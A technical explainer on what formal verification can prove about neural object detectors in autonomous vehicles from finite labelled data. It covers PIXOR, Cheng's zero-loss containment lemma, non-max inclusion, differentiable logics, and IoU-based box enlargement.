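# Formal guarantees for learned perception in autonomous vehicles: what can be proven about neural detectors from a finite set of labelled data

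## Detectors, labelled data and five kinds of guarantee

An autonomous vehicle has to locate the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it before it can plan a path between them. It uses an *object detector*, a neural network that turns a camera image or a lidar scan into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a score. Engineers train the network to reproduce the boxes that people or software tools have drawn around every object in a collection of recorded scenes. The collection is always finite, so vehicles will meet scenes that nobody has recorded. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, can prove some statements about a detector from this finite data alone, but others need further assumptions about the road, the sensors or the rest of the vehicle.

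### From a lidar scan to a list of boxes

A lidar measures distances with laser pulses. One full sweep typically gives around 100,000 irregularly spaced points, but a standard image-processing network needs its input on a regular grid. *PIXOR* (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2019) presents a detector of the same name that places the points on a grid seen from above. This view suits traffic because vehicles stand on the ground and do not overlap when seen from above. The grid divides the ground into cells of 0.1 m, up to 70 m ahead of the vehicle and 40 m to either side, and divides the height into 35 slices. Each small cube holds a 1 if a lidar point falls inside it and a 0 otherwise. Two more layers cover points outside the height range, and a third records how strongly the surface reflected the laser. The full array has 800 × 700 × 38 entries, about 21 million numbers.

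PIXOR is a *single-stage* detector: it goes straight from the grid to final predictions, without first proposing regions that might contain an object. Its output is a coarser grid of 200 × 175 cells, each 0.4 m wide and 0.4 m long on the ground. For every one of these 35,000 cells the network computes seven numbers:

- a score for the presence of a car;
- the cosine and sine of the car's heading angle φ;
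- the offsets dx and dy from the centre of the cell to the centre of the car;
- the logarithms of the car's width and length.

Suppose a cell is centred 20.2 m ahead of the vehicle and 3.0 m to the right. If the network outputs an offset of 0.5 m forward and 0.1 m to the right, a heading of zero, a width of 1.8 m and a length of 4.0 m, the decoded box is centred 20.7 m ahead and 3.1 m to the right, and extends from 18.7 m to 22.7 m ahead.

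Most cells contain only road or air, so the detector discards every cell whose score does not exceed the *class threshold* t. Duplicates remain, because a car of 1.8 m by 4.0 m covers the area of about 45 output cells, and many of them produce a box for it with slightly different offsets. To recognise duplicates, the software computes the *intersection over union* (IoU) of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Sliding one of two identical car-sized boxes forward by 0.4 m lowers the IoU to 0.82, and sliding it by 1 m lowers it to 0.6.

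*Non-max suppression* then moves the highest-scoring box to the final output, deletes every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold q, and repeats both steps until no boxes remain. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020), which builds a set of proofs on PIXOR, gives the example of two neighbouring cells that predict boxes for the same vehicle with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The algorithm deletes the 0.8 box even if it fits the vehicle better. This step is fixed, runs after the network and plays no part in training.

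### Labels, training loss and errors

An object's *label* is the box that a person or a tool has drawn for it in a recorded scene. The label can differ from the real car or person on the road, for instance when the annotator sees only the rear of a car and guesses its length. A *training set* is a finite list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y contains the labels for that input.

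The *training loss* is a number that grows with the gap between prediction and label, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Yang and colleagues use the sum of two terms. The first penalises wrong scores over all output cells, weighted so that the many empty cells don't dominate. The second penalises errors in the six geometry numbers, but only at cells that belong to an object. Cheng points out that a standard loss like this reaches zero only when the prediction matches the label exactly, which practically never happens.

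Engineers evaluate the finished detector on a *test set* of labelled scenes that they kept out of training. A labelled car counts as found if the IoU between its label and a reported box is at least a chosen value, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.7. A labelled car without such a box is a *false negative*, and a reported box without a matching car is a *false positive*. Raising t removes false positives but adds false negatives. The counts also depend on evaluation conventions. The PIXOR evaluation on KITTI, a public driving dataset, covers only the class "car" and ignores vans, trucks and trams, so a missed van does not count as a false negative.

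IoU is also a poor measure of whether a box is safe to steer around. A predicted box 2.8 m long, inside a label 4.0 m long and of the same width, has an IoU of 0.7 and passes the test, but leaves 1.2 m of the car outside it. Proofs about safety therefore tend to use *containment*, which requires the predicted box, after any enlargement, to cover the whole label or the whole object.

Which type of error is more dangerous depends on whether a human is driving. For a self-driving vehicle, Cheng treats missed objects near the vehicle as the safety problem and ghost objects as a performance problem. For emergency braking in a car with a human driver, ghost objects are the greater danger, because the driver can still react to a missed obstacle, while braking suddenly for a ghost risks a rear-end collision.

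### Why examples stand in for a specification

A proof of correctness needs a definition of "correct". *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets out the standard scheme, in which a verification problem consists of a system, its environment and a formal specification. Some neural networks fit this scheme well. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, receives the position of an intruding aircraft as numbers and outputs a command, so engineers can write its requirements as inequalities. In *CAMUS* (2019), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues contrast this with a car's perception software, where one would like to prove that the detector finds all the pedestrians in any image that contains them. The theorem would have to describe all such images, in any weather and from any camera angle, and each pedestrian's position. Nobody has such a description,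 so Girard-Satabin and colleagues write the theorem with question marks in place of both the input set and the property. They add that anyone who could extract the pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the original problem.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) treats "pedestrian" as a function from pixel arrays to yes or no and looks for sufficient and necessary conditions on it. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a nearly sufficient condition for a standing object to be a pedestrian, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Being less than 8 feet tall is a nearly necessary condition, but a dustbin also meets it. Many images meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so these conditions don't determine whether they show a pedestrian. The sufficient condition also has a deeper flaw, the *grounding problem*,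 because it defines "pedestrian" through "leg" and "torso", which have no definition in pixels either. Partial specifications are still useful. For example, one can require that a pedestrian stays a pedestrian when the image content moves one pixel to the right. Such a rule constrains infinitely many inputs, which no dataset can do.

Two proposals replace the missing definition with something computable. Girard-Satabin and colleagues include a driving simulator in the theorem, because its settings specify exactly how many pedestrians are in a generated image and where. The proof then covers pedestrians as the simulator draws them. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses a second trained network to define, say, a stop sign, so the proof is only as good as that second network.

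In everyday engineering, labelled data stand in for the missing specification. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the common view that the labelled data are the specification and the neural network is the implementation. Such a specification defines the right answer only for the n labelled inputs. A wrong label is also an error in the specification, so a detector that reproduces a box drawn 20 cm too short counts as correct.

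### The operational design domain

A manufacturer can at least limit the conditions the detector has to handle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the *operational design domain* (ODD) as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. An ODD might be certain city streets in daylight with no more than light rain. According to the University of York's guide for safety engineers, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within these conditions and detects when they no longer hold.

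ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft of the international standard, sorts ODD attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. These terms describe the world outside the sensor. "Daylight, light rain, city street" does not specify which arrays of 21 million numbers the lidar can produce there, so an ODD does not provide the input set missing from the unfinished theorem.

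### Five kinds of guarantee

Guarantees about detectors differ mainly in what they quantify over. The computer scientist Seshia separates specifications for a whole system from those for a learned component. For components, he distinguishes local from global robustness and lists guarantees that rest on assumptions about a distribution. The five kinds below follow similar lines. To illustrate them, we can imagine a grey car parked at a kerb that a test vehicle has scanned 500 times on daytime drives, with a label for each scan.

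| Kind | Quantifies over | Statement about the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset guarantee | every example in a given finite set | In each of the 500 recorded scans, a reported box covers the car's label. |
| Region guarantee | every input in a mathematically described set | For every grid whose entries differ from those of scan 17 by at most 0.01, a reported box covers the label of scan 17. |
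| Statistical guarantee | random inputs from a stated distribution | On a random daytime drive past the car, the probability that no reported box covers its label is at most β = 0.001. |
| Domain-wide guarantee | every input the vehicle can meet in its ODD | Whenever the vehicle scans the car within its ODD, a reported box covers the car. |
| Vehicle guarantee | what the vehicle does | The vehicle does not hit the car. |

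Any of these can be a *conditional guarantee*, a proven statement that the output has some property if a premise holds. It guarantees nothing where the premise fails. For example, Cheng proves a lemma that if a suitably relaxed loss is zero on a labelled example, an enlarged box contains the label.

**From dataset to region.** Suppose the detector finds the car in scan 17 with a score of 0.51, and the threshold t is 0.5. A slight change in the measured reflectance could lower the score to 0.49, and the detector would then miss the car. To rule this out, we need a bound on how fast the score s can change. Assume |s(x) − s(x₁₇)| ≤ L · ‖x − x₁₇‖ for every grid x, where ‖·‖ is the largest change in any single entry and L is a known constant. The score then stays above t for every grid closer to scan 17 than (s(x₁₇) − t)/L. This radius is 0.02 if L = 0.5, which is enough to cover the region in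 the table, but only 0.0001 if L = 100, which is too small. The position and size of the box need similar bounds, and non-max suppression must not replace the box with a worse one.

**From region to statistics.** Proofs for regions around all 500 scans can still leave out almost every future scan. If the car stands 0.1 m further along the kerb, lidar points fall into neighbouring cells, and some entries jump from 0 to 1, a hundred times the permitted change. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, make the same objection. Nobody can predict all future inputs, they argue, so it is unclear what assurance robustness around individual points provides. The proofs support a statistical guarantee about future scans if the regions together have a probability of at least 1 − β under the stated distribution and each region's label stays correct throughout it. Analysing the network's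 weights cannot establish either condition, because both are claims about the world.

**From statistics to the whole domain.** A detector can meet a miss-rate bound of 0.001 and still overlook the car every time a cyclist passes it, if this happens on fewer than one drive in a thousand. It can even miss the car on scan 17, so a statistical guarantee does not imply a dataset guarantee. A statistical guarantee would extend to the whole domain if every possible scan had a probability greater than β, because a single missed scan would then break the bound. With 21 million entries per scan, there are far too many possible scans for this. The distribution in the table also leaves out night drives, which the ODD may allow, and its labels may not match the actual car.

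**From the domain to the vehicle.** Girard-Satabin and colleagues split the goal of not running over pedestrians into two properties: the software detects all pedestrians, and the vehicle avoids all detected ones. A domain-wide guarantee covers only detection. The vehicle can still hit a detected car if it brakes too late or the road is icy. Ruling this out also requires a proof that the planner, brakes and steering can handle the remaining perception error. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys such proofs. Some use a *perception contract*, a bound on perception error that the rest of the vehicle provably tolerates. Conversely, a vehicle can miss the parked car in one scan and still avoid it if it retains the detection from the previous scan.

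Regulators set their requirements for the whole vehicle. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 ask for driving at least as good as a competent human's, and manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials. A draft UN Regulation on the approval of driverless vehicles is still pending, and the contracting parties have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). The EU regulation lists missed detections among the hazards that a manufacturer must address, but its criterion is the overall risk to occupants and other road users, compared with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar service.

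## If the loss is zero, the enlarged box contains the label

A planner can steer around only the parts of a car that the detector's box covers. Cheng redesigned the PIXOR detector so that if the training loss is zero, the predicted box, enlarged by a known margin, contains the whole label. The proof takes a few lines of trigonometry, but it leaves open the harder question of whether training ever brings the loss to zero.

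### Stricter demands near the vehicle

Cheng's specification divides the space around the vehicle by how critical it is, and the division depends on what the rest of the vehicle can do. For example, a car that travels at 50 km/h and takes one second to react covers about 14 m before the brakes act. Braking at 6 m/s², it covers another 16 m before it stops, so it has to detect a stationary obstacle at least 30 m ahead. A critical area 30 m long and 10 m wide would take up 1,875 of PIXOR's 35,000 output cells.

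Inside the critical area, Cheng requires that there be no false negatives on the training set, that each box stay close to its label, and that both properties hold under small perturbations. A low average miss rate doesn't satisfy the first requirement, since the few missed cars might all be directly in front of the vehicle. The requirement covers only labelled cars in the training set, so meeting it gives only a dataset guarantee.

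### A loss with a tolerance

Where a standard loss demands an exact match, Cheng treats every value within a tolerance δ of the label as correct. For an output cell that belongs to a labelled car, let s be the score, f₁, …, f₆ the six geometry numbers that the network predicts, and y₁, …, y₆ their label values. The loss that Cheng's code computes at this cell is

max(t − s, 0) + Σₖ [ max(yₖ − δ − fₖ, 0) + max(fₖ − yₖ − δ, 0) ].

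Suppose δ is 0.1 and the label's centre lies 0.50 m ahead of the cell's centre. A predicted offset of 0.57 m adds nothing to the loss, and an offset of 0.63 m adds 0.03.

Lemma 1 in Cheng's paper concerns a cell on a labelled car where the loss is zero. Let the predicted box at this cell have length l and width w. Move its front and rear edges outward by d + d_l each, and its left and right edges outward by d + d_w each. The enlarged box then contains the label, provided the buffers are at least

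- d = √2 · δ, for the error in the centre;
- d_l = ½ (10^δ · l · cos φ + 10^δ · w · sin φ − l), for errors in size and heading along the box;
- d_w = ½ (10^δ · l · sin φ + 10^δ · w · cos φ − w), for the same errors across the box.

Here φ is the largest heading error the tolerance permits. The factor 10^δ appears because the lemma uses base-10 logarithms of length and width.

The proof goes as follows.

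1. The loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so if it is zero, every term is zero. The score is then at least t, and each geometry number lies within δ of its label value.
2. The predicted centre is off by at most δ in the forward direction and at most δ sideways. By Pythagoras, the two centres are at most √2 · δ apart. This also bounds the error along either axis of the predicted box, whichever way the box points, and gives d.
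3. The logarithms of the predicted and labelled lengths differ by at most δ, so the label is at most 10^δ · l long. In the same way, it is at most 10^δ · w wide.
4. The label's cosine and sine are the coordinates of the tip of an arrow of length 1. The tip of the predicted arrow lies within √2 · δ of it. The angle between the arrows is largest when the predicted arrow just touches the circle of radius √2 · δ around the label's tip, and at that point its sine is √2 · δ. The heading error is therefore at most the angle φ with sin φ = √2 · δ.
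5. A rectangle of length L and width W, turned by φ relative to the predicted box, reaches ½ (L cos φ + W sin φ) from its own centre along the predicted box. Across the predicted box, it reaches ½ (L sin φ + W cos φ).
6. Insert the largest L and W from step 3 and add the centre error from step 2. Along the predicted box, no corner of the label is then farther from the predicted centre than d + ½ (10^δ · l · cos φ + 10^δ · w · sin φ). This equals l/2 + d + d_l, which is exactly where the enlarged box ends. The same calculation across the box gives w/2 + d + d_w. All four corners of the label lie inside the enlarged box, so the whole label does.

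Step 6 measures from the centre to one edge, so each edge needs the full buffer of d + d_l and the box grows by twice that. Adding d + d_l only once to the total length covers half the possible error at each end.

Step 5 uses the largest permitted angle, φ, which is the worst case only while the rectangle's reach grows with the angle. For a 6 m by 2.5 m box, this holds up to 22.6°, well beyond any angle used below. For a very long, narrow box, Step 5 must instead use the worst angle between zero and φ.

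### The size of the buffer

The buffers depend on the predicted length and width. To use the same buffers for all cars, Cheng assumes that a predicted car is at most 6 m long and 2.5 m wide. Smaller boxes need smaller buffers, so the buffers for the largest box are sufficient for every car within these limits.

| | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest heading error φ | 0.8° | 10° |
| d | 0.014 m | 0.141 m |
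| d_l | 0.088 m | 0.993 m |
| d_w | 0.072 m | 0.956 m |
| Buffer at the front and at the rear | 0.10 m | 1.13 m |
| Buffer on the left and on the right | 0.09 m | 1.10 m |
| Enlarged box | 6.20 m × 2.67 m | 8.27 m × 4.69 m |

The second column uses a rounded angle bound of 10°, slightly above the 8.1° that follows from step 4.

A buffer of 10 cm hardly affects driving, but a buffer of 1.1 m turns an ordinary car 1.8 m wide into a box 4.0 m wide, which does not fit in a 3.5 m lane. A planner that avoids these boxes would treat cars in the next lane as partly blocking its own. The smaller tolerance, δ = 0.01, prevents this but makes zero loss much harder to achieve, because the network has to place the centre of the car within 1 cm in each direction using an input grid with cells 10 cm wide.

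Most of the large buffer comes from using the same δ for quantities with different units. A tolerance of 0.1 means 10 cm for the centre, but for the base-10 logarithm of the length it means 26%, so a prediction of 6 m is compatible with a label of 7.55 m. The proof also works with separate tolerances. If we keep 0.1 m for the centre and allow only 0.02 for the logarithms, the cosine and the sine, the buffers fall to 0.32 m at each end and 0.29 m on each side. For a network that predicts natural logarithms, the factor is e^δ, which is smaller than 10^δ, and at δ = 0.01 the buffers are then only 0.06 m and 0.07 m.

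One can also reward containment during training instead of adding a buffer afterwards. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) adds a term based on *intersection over ground truth* to common detection losses. This measure divides the overlap of prediction and label by the area of the label, so it equals 1 exactly when the prediction contains the label. A box of 5.2 m by 2.9 m around a label of 4.0 m by 1.8 m scores 1, although its IoU is only 0.48. A box as large as the whole road would also score 1, so the new term can't replace the usual accuracy terms.

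### Keeping the right box

Lemma 1 applies to the box from a single cell, but non-max suppression can delete that box and keep a less accurate one with a higher score.

Suppose a labelled car extends from 18.7 m to 22.7 m ahead of the vehicle. One cell predicts exactly this box with a score of 0.8 and has zero loss. A neighbouring cell predicts a box from 19.3 m to 23.3 m with a score of 0.9. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.74, so with a suppression threshold of q = 0.5 the algorithm deletes the accurate one. Even with a 0.10 m buffer, the surviving box begins at 19.2 m and leaves the nearest 0.5 m of the car uncovered. The lemma holds for the deleted box, but the vehicle plans with the surviving one, so its path could pass through the uncovered part of the car.

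Cheng replaces this step with *non-max inclusion*. The algorithm also starts from the highest-scoring box and finds others that overlap it strongly, but it expands the first box to include them instead of deleting them. In the example, the final box covers at least the stretch from 18.6 m to 23.4 m. In every round, each remaining box either becomes part of an output box or is left for a later round, so every box with a score above t ends up inside some output box. The containment from Lemma 1 therefore still holds, provided the software enlarges each box before merging it. If it merges first, the merged box may point in a different direction from the accurate one, and the buffers of Lemma 1 no longer apply.

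The drawback is that the boxes get larger. In Cheng's trial, the algorithm merged up to 20 boxes for one vehicle, and the results were up to 60% wider and up to 30% longer. At those maximums, the box for an ordinary car of 4.0 m by 1.8 m would grow to 5.2 m by 2.9 m. If all the merged boxes had been within 0.01 of the label values, merging them would have widened the box for such a car by less than 15%, so at least some of them were probably well outside the smaller tolerance.

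Non-max inclusion makes the premise easier to meet in one respect, because the lemma requires zero loss at only one of the many output cells on a car. The merged box contains that cell's enlarged box whatever the other cells predict. With non-max suppression, a single inaccurate cell with a high score is enough to invalidate the guarantee.

### Whether the loss is ever zero

Lemma 1 holds for every network with PIXOR's output format, even one with random weights, because the proof does not use the weights. A random network's loss is almost never zero, so the lemma is useless for it. For a trained network, the lemma's usefulness depends on how often the loss is zero, which only measurements can establish.

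The formula in Cheng's paper makes the premise far harder to satisfy than necessary. Read literally, it gives a distance of zero between a prediction and its tolerance interval only when the prediction is at one of the interval's two ends. For a label value of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.1, predictions of 0.40 and 0.60 would have zero loss, but a perfect prediction of 0.50 would not. Each of the six geometry numbers would have to equal one of two values exactly, which leaves 64 points in a six-dimensional space. The PyTorch code in the same paper instead gives zero loss throughout the interval. The lemma holds either way, because a number at the end of the interval is still within δ of the label. The formula presumably contains a slip in notation, but someone who implemented the detector from it alone would train the detector towards the wrong targets.

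Cheng tests the design on KITTI and shows that it can be built, but reports no training run in which the loss reached zero over a whole dataset. Even with the correct formula, the dataset guarantee therefore remains conditional on zero loss for every labelled car.

For a finite dataset, the lemma adds little to the evidence about a given network. To apply it, an engineer would run the network on every labelled scene and look for at least one zero-loss cell per car. With the same outputs, the engineer could check directly whether each enlarged box contains its label. The direct check is less demanding, because a box can contain its label even when one of its numbers misses the tolerance. The lemma is more useful for design, since it gives the required buffer before training starts and turns containment into a training objective for gradient descent. It is also the starting point for a second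 lemma, which extends the result to slightly perturbed features inside the network.

The vehicle has no labels on the road, so it cannot compute the loss. A network that reached zero loss by memorising its training scenes would satisfy the premise on all of them but could still fail on a new scene. While driving, the vehicle can check only the size cap in the premise, because it has the predicted length and width. For a predicted bus of 12 m by 2.5 m and δ = 0.1, the formulas require a buffer of 1.85 m at each end, so the fixed buffer of 1.13 m would leave up to 0.7 m uncovered. The software can either reject the fixed buffer for such a box or compute a new one from the predicted size.

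### Losses built from logical constraints

Cheng's loss belongs to a larger family. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, present a system that translates any logical constraint on a network into a loss. The constraint can compare real-valued terms and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The main rules are short:

- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0);
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the losses of A and B;
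- "A or B" becomes their product.

The system has no separate rule for "not", so it rewrites the constraint, turning "not (a ≤ b)" into "b < a". Fischer and colleagues then prove that the loss is zero if and only if the constraint holds. This follows from the rules because a sum of two non-negative numbers is zero exactly when both are zero, and a product is zero exactly when at least one factor is.

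Cheng requires a cell on a labelled car to have a score of at least t and each geometry number to be at least yₖ − δ and at most yₖ + δ. Applying the DL2 rules to these conditions produces exactly the loss in the PyTorch code. A score of exactly t has zero loss, but PIXOR reports a cell only if its score exceeds t. DL2 handles such strict inequalities by adding a penalty when the two sides are equal. Training against a threshold slightly above t has the same effect.

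Researchers call systems of this kind *differentiable logics*, because training by gradient descent needs a loss that has a slope almost everywhere, as well as a correct zero. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with the constraint that two numbers both equal 1. An older translation, from Probabilistic Soft Logic, uses the function max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0). This function is flat at the starting point (0.2, 0.2), so gradient descent stops there even though the constraint fails. The DL2 loss |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1| slopes towards the solution from the same point.

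#### Soundness

A proof about such a loss shows that the loss represents the constraint faithfully. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) calls a logic *sound* if a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the specification, and *complete* if a network that satisfies the specification has a low loss. (Other papers use "sound" to mean both.) Lemma 1 requires only soundness. Cheng's printed distance formula is sound but not complete, because it assigns a positive loss to most predictions within the tolerance. The PyTorch version is both sound and complete.

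Some well-known logics fail the test. Łukasiewicz logic assigns truth values from 0 (false) to 1 (true) and can compute "A or B" as min(a + b, 1), which makes "A or B" fully true when A and B are each only half true. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares seven logics in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It lists Łukasiewicz logic as not adequate with respect to ordinary true-or-false logic, and DL2 as adequate.

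The formalisation also uncovered mistakes in earlier proofs on paper, including some of the team's own. They had to rescale comparisons between numbers to the range from 0 to 1, and had not written out a proof for this step because it seemed obviously correct, but it was wrong. In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier path-planning system whose code, like Cheng's, differed from its published mathematics. They proved their own loss sound in the proof assistant Isabelle and used Isabelle to generate the code from the verified definition. The same method would remove any doubt about which version of Cheng's loss the lemma covers.

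#### When the loss is small but not zero

Cheng's loss is exactly zero over an entire range of predictions, so it can be zero for a single cell. Capucci and colleagues consider a theorem about exactly zero loss to be of little use because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. Their objection is fair for a whole dataset but too strong for a single cell.

The guarantee can also hold when the loss is small but positive. The loss is a sum of non-negative terms, so if the total at a cell is ε, no single term exceeds ε. Every geometry number then lies within δ + ε of its label value, and the proof of Lemma 1 still holds with δ + ε in place of δ. For δ = 0.01 and a loss of 0.02, the buffers grow from about 0.10 m and 0.09 m to about 0.31 m and 0.27 m. A separate check that the score exceeds t is still needed, because otherwise the detector reports no box.

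This extension requires the loss at the individual cell, but engineers usually monitor an average. An average of 0.0001 over the 35,000 cells of one scan allows a single cell to have a loss of 3.5, and that cell could be the only one on a distant car.

Capucci and colleagues propose a more general solution, a logic in which satisfaction is a matter of degree. They prove that, for specifications without quantifiers such as "for all", the degree equals e raised to the power of minus the loss, so every value of the loss has a logical meaning. For a vehicle, someone must still decide which degree is good enough, because a label either lies inside the box or sticks out of it.

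*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logic for training. Negative values count as true and positive values as false, so a network can satisfy a constraint by a margin. The soundness theorem covers a version of the logic that takes the maximum for "and" and the minimum for "or", but training uses smooth approximations of these functions. For a pure "and", such as Cheng's requirement, the approximation is safe because it is never smaller than the true maximum. For an "or", the approximation can make a false statement count as true. With a smoothing parameter of 2, two false statements with a loss of 0.1 each combine into a loss of about −0.25. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved a bound that links the loss measured in testing to satisfaction of the exact constraint.

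#### Constraints beyond the dataset

Cheng's lemma covers only the labelled scans, but differentiable logics can also express constraints on unrecorded inputs. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) train networks on properties of the form "for every input x that satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". The method suits controllers such as ACAS Xu, where P can be a list of ranges for distances, angles and speeds. A lidar detector has no such description of its inputs, so P can only describe small regions around labelled scans.

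Driving researchers have also begun to use logical losses. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes MOD-CL, an object detector that gives each box several labels, such as "car" and "turning", and is trained with a loss that penalizes label combinations that break given rules. These rules constrain which labels can occur together but not where the box lies, so a box's labels can satisfy every rule even when half the car is outside the box.

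When a constraint covers a whole region, training can't evaluate the loss at every input, so DL2 searches for an input that violates the constraint and trains the network on what it finds. A failed search doesn't prove that the constraint holds, and experiments by Flinkow and colleagues show how misleading it can be. They trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of clothes and shoes. The constraint was that no small change to an image of clothing may make any type of footwear score higher than the correct class, and vice versa. For networks trained with DL2, an automated attack found no violation for 99.8% of the test images. A formal verifier then examined a random subset of these images and proved the constraint for only 31.0%. It ran out of time on 36.6%, and the remaining third or so had counterexamples that the attack had missed. For networks trained with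 the newer logic, the verifier proved the constraint for 87.2%, which a low loss alone could not have established.

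## From the label to the object: enlarging boxes and the premises this needs

Cheng's zero-loss lemma applies only where a specially designed loss is zero, and its guarantee covers only the label. But manufacturers often have a finished detector whose boxes are slightly off, and the vehicle has to avoid the pedestrian, wherever the annotator drew the box. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich proposed a simpler remedy, which is to enlarge every box the network produces without changing the network. A proof of a few lines shows how much enlargement is needed to cover a label. Proving that the enlarged box also covers the pedestrian requires further premises, and new annotations of public driving datasets show that one of them is often false.

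### Why a higher IoU can be less safe

Suppose a camera image shows a pedestrian whose label is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall. One detector predicts a box that covers the left 28 pixels of the label at full height, which gives an IoU of 0.7. Another predicts a box of 60 by 150 pixels that contains the whole label, which gives an IoU of 0.44. A benchmark that requires an IoU of 0.5 counts the narrow box as correct and the large one as an error.

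The ranking reverses for a planner that treats everything outside the boxes as free space and keeps no distance of its own. The planned path could pass through the 12-pixel strip that the narrow box leaves uncovered, which is 18 cm wide if the label is 60 cm wide in reality. A path that stays out of the large box cannot touch the pedestrian. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, use a similar pair of boxes to show that a better IoU doesn't imply a safer detection. They call a detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box.

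### Enlargement measured on the training data

Cheng and colleagues calculate the enlargement from the training images. For every predicted box that fails to cover its label, they measure how much wider and taller it would have to be. In their example, one box must be 1.9 times as wide, another must be 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall, and a third already covers its label. The software stores the largest factor for each dimension, 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, and applies both to every box the detector produces on the road.

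The narrow box from the example above would widen from 28 to 53 pixels and just reach the right edge of the label. An accurate box grows by the same factors, to 2.28 times its original area.

By construction, this measured rule covers the label of every training pedestrian that the detector found, but the next pedestrian could still need a factor of 2.0. Cheng and colleagues recommend allowing for variation in the training data but don't determine how much. The stored factors also depend entirely on the worst boxes, so one poor prediction among thousands enlarges every later box.

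### Enlargement derived from the IoU

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replace the measurement with a worst-case proof. They consider boxes in a camera image, whose sides are all horizontal or vertical. Enlarging a box by a factor k multiplies its width and height by k and keeps its centre fixed. Their theorem states that if the IoU of prediction and label is at least q, the factor

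k = (2 − q)/q

is always enough to cover the label, and no smaller factor is enough in every case.

For the proof, let P be the predicted box, G the label and I their overlap, which is also a rectangle.

1. The union of P and G contains G, so it is at least as large as G. If the IoU is at least q, the area of I is therefore at least q times the area of G.
2. I lies inside G and cannot be taller than G. To have q times the area, it must be at least q times as wide. By the same reasoning, it is at least q times as tall.
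3. Let w be the width of I. Then G is at most w/q wide and extends beyond I by at most w/q − w. In the worst case all of this lies on one side, because I touches the opposite edge of G.
4. To reach the far edge of G from a fixed centre, the half-width of I has to grow from w/2 to w/2 + (w/q − w). Dividing by w/2 gives 1 + 2(1/q − 1), which equals (2 − q)/q. The same factor works for the height.
5. P contains I, and this remains true when both grow by the factor k around their own centres. The gap between their edges on either side is the difference of the half-widths minus or plus the distance between the centres. Enlargement multiplies the difference by k and leaves the distance between the centres unchanged, so neither gap can become negative. The enlarged P therefore contains the enlarged I, which contains G.

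A predicted box that covers exactly the left half of the 40-pixel label shows why q = 0.5 requires a factor of 3. The box is 20 pixels wide and its centre lies 30 pixels from the right edge of the label, so its half-width has to grow from 10 to 30 pixels. The direction of a box's error is unknown, so the software has to triple the width and height of every box, which multiplies the area by nine even when the original box was perfect.

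Solving the formula for q gives the minimum IoU that a factor k requires, q = 2/(1 + k). A factor of 1.5 is safe if the IoU never falls below 0.8. The measured factors of 1.9 and 1.2 would have this worst-case guarantee only if the IoU never fell below 0.91, because the smaller factor sets the requirement.

Schuster and colleagues compared the two rules on 738 training images from the driving simulator CARLA, using YOLOv5s, a small general-purpose detector. They measured the factor by which each predicted box had to be widened to cover the car's label.

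| IoU of at least | Worst-case factor | Largest measured factor | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.000 | 4.400 | 1.083 | 0.176 | 2.141 |
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 2.261 | 1.075 | 0.118 | 1.780 |
| 0.7 | 1.857 | 1.588 | 1.057 | 0.078 | 1.524 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 | 0.030 | 1.202 |

At q = 0.5, the average box needs to be widened by a factor of only 1.075, but the worst one needs 2.261, ten standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, a value more than six standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in a billion cases. But a factor of 1.780, the mean plus six standard deviations, would leave part of at least one training car uncovered. Schuster and colleagues mention Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't require a normal distribution. For values more than six standard deviations from the mean, it gives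 a probability of at most 2.8%, and only if the measured mean and standard deviation are the true ones.

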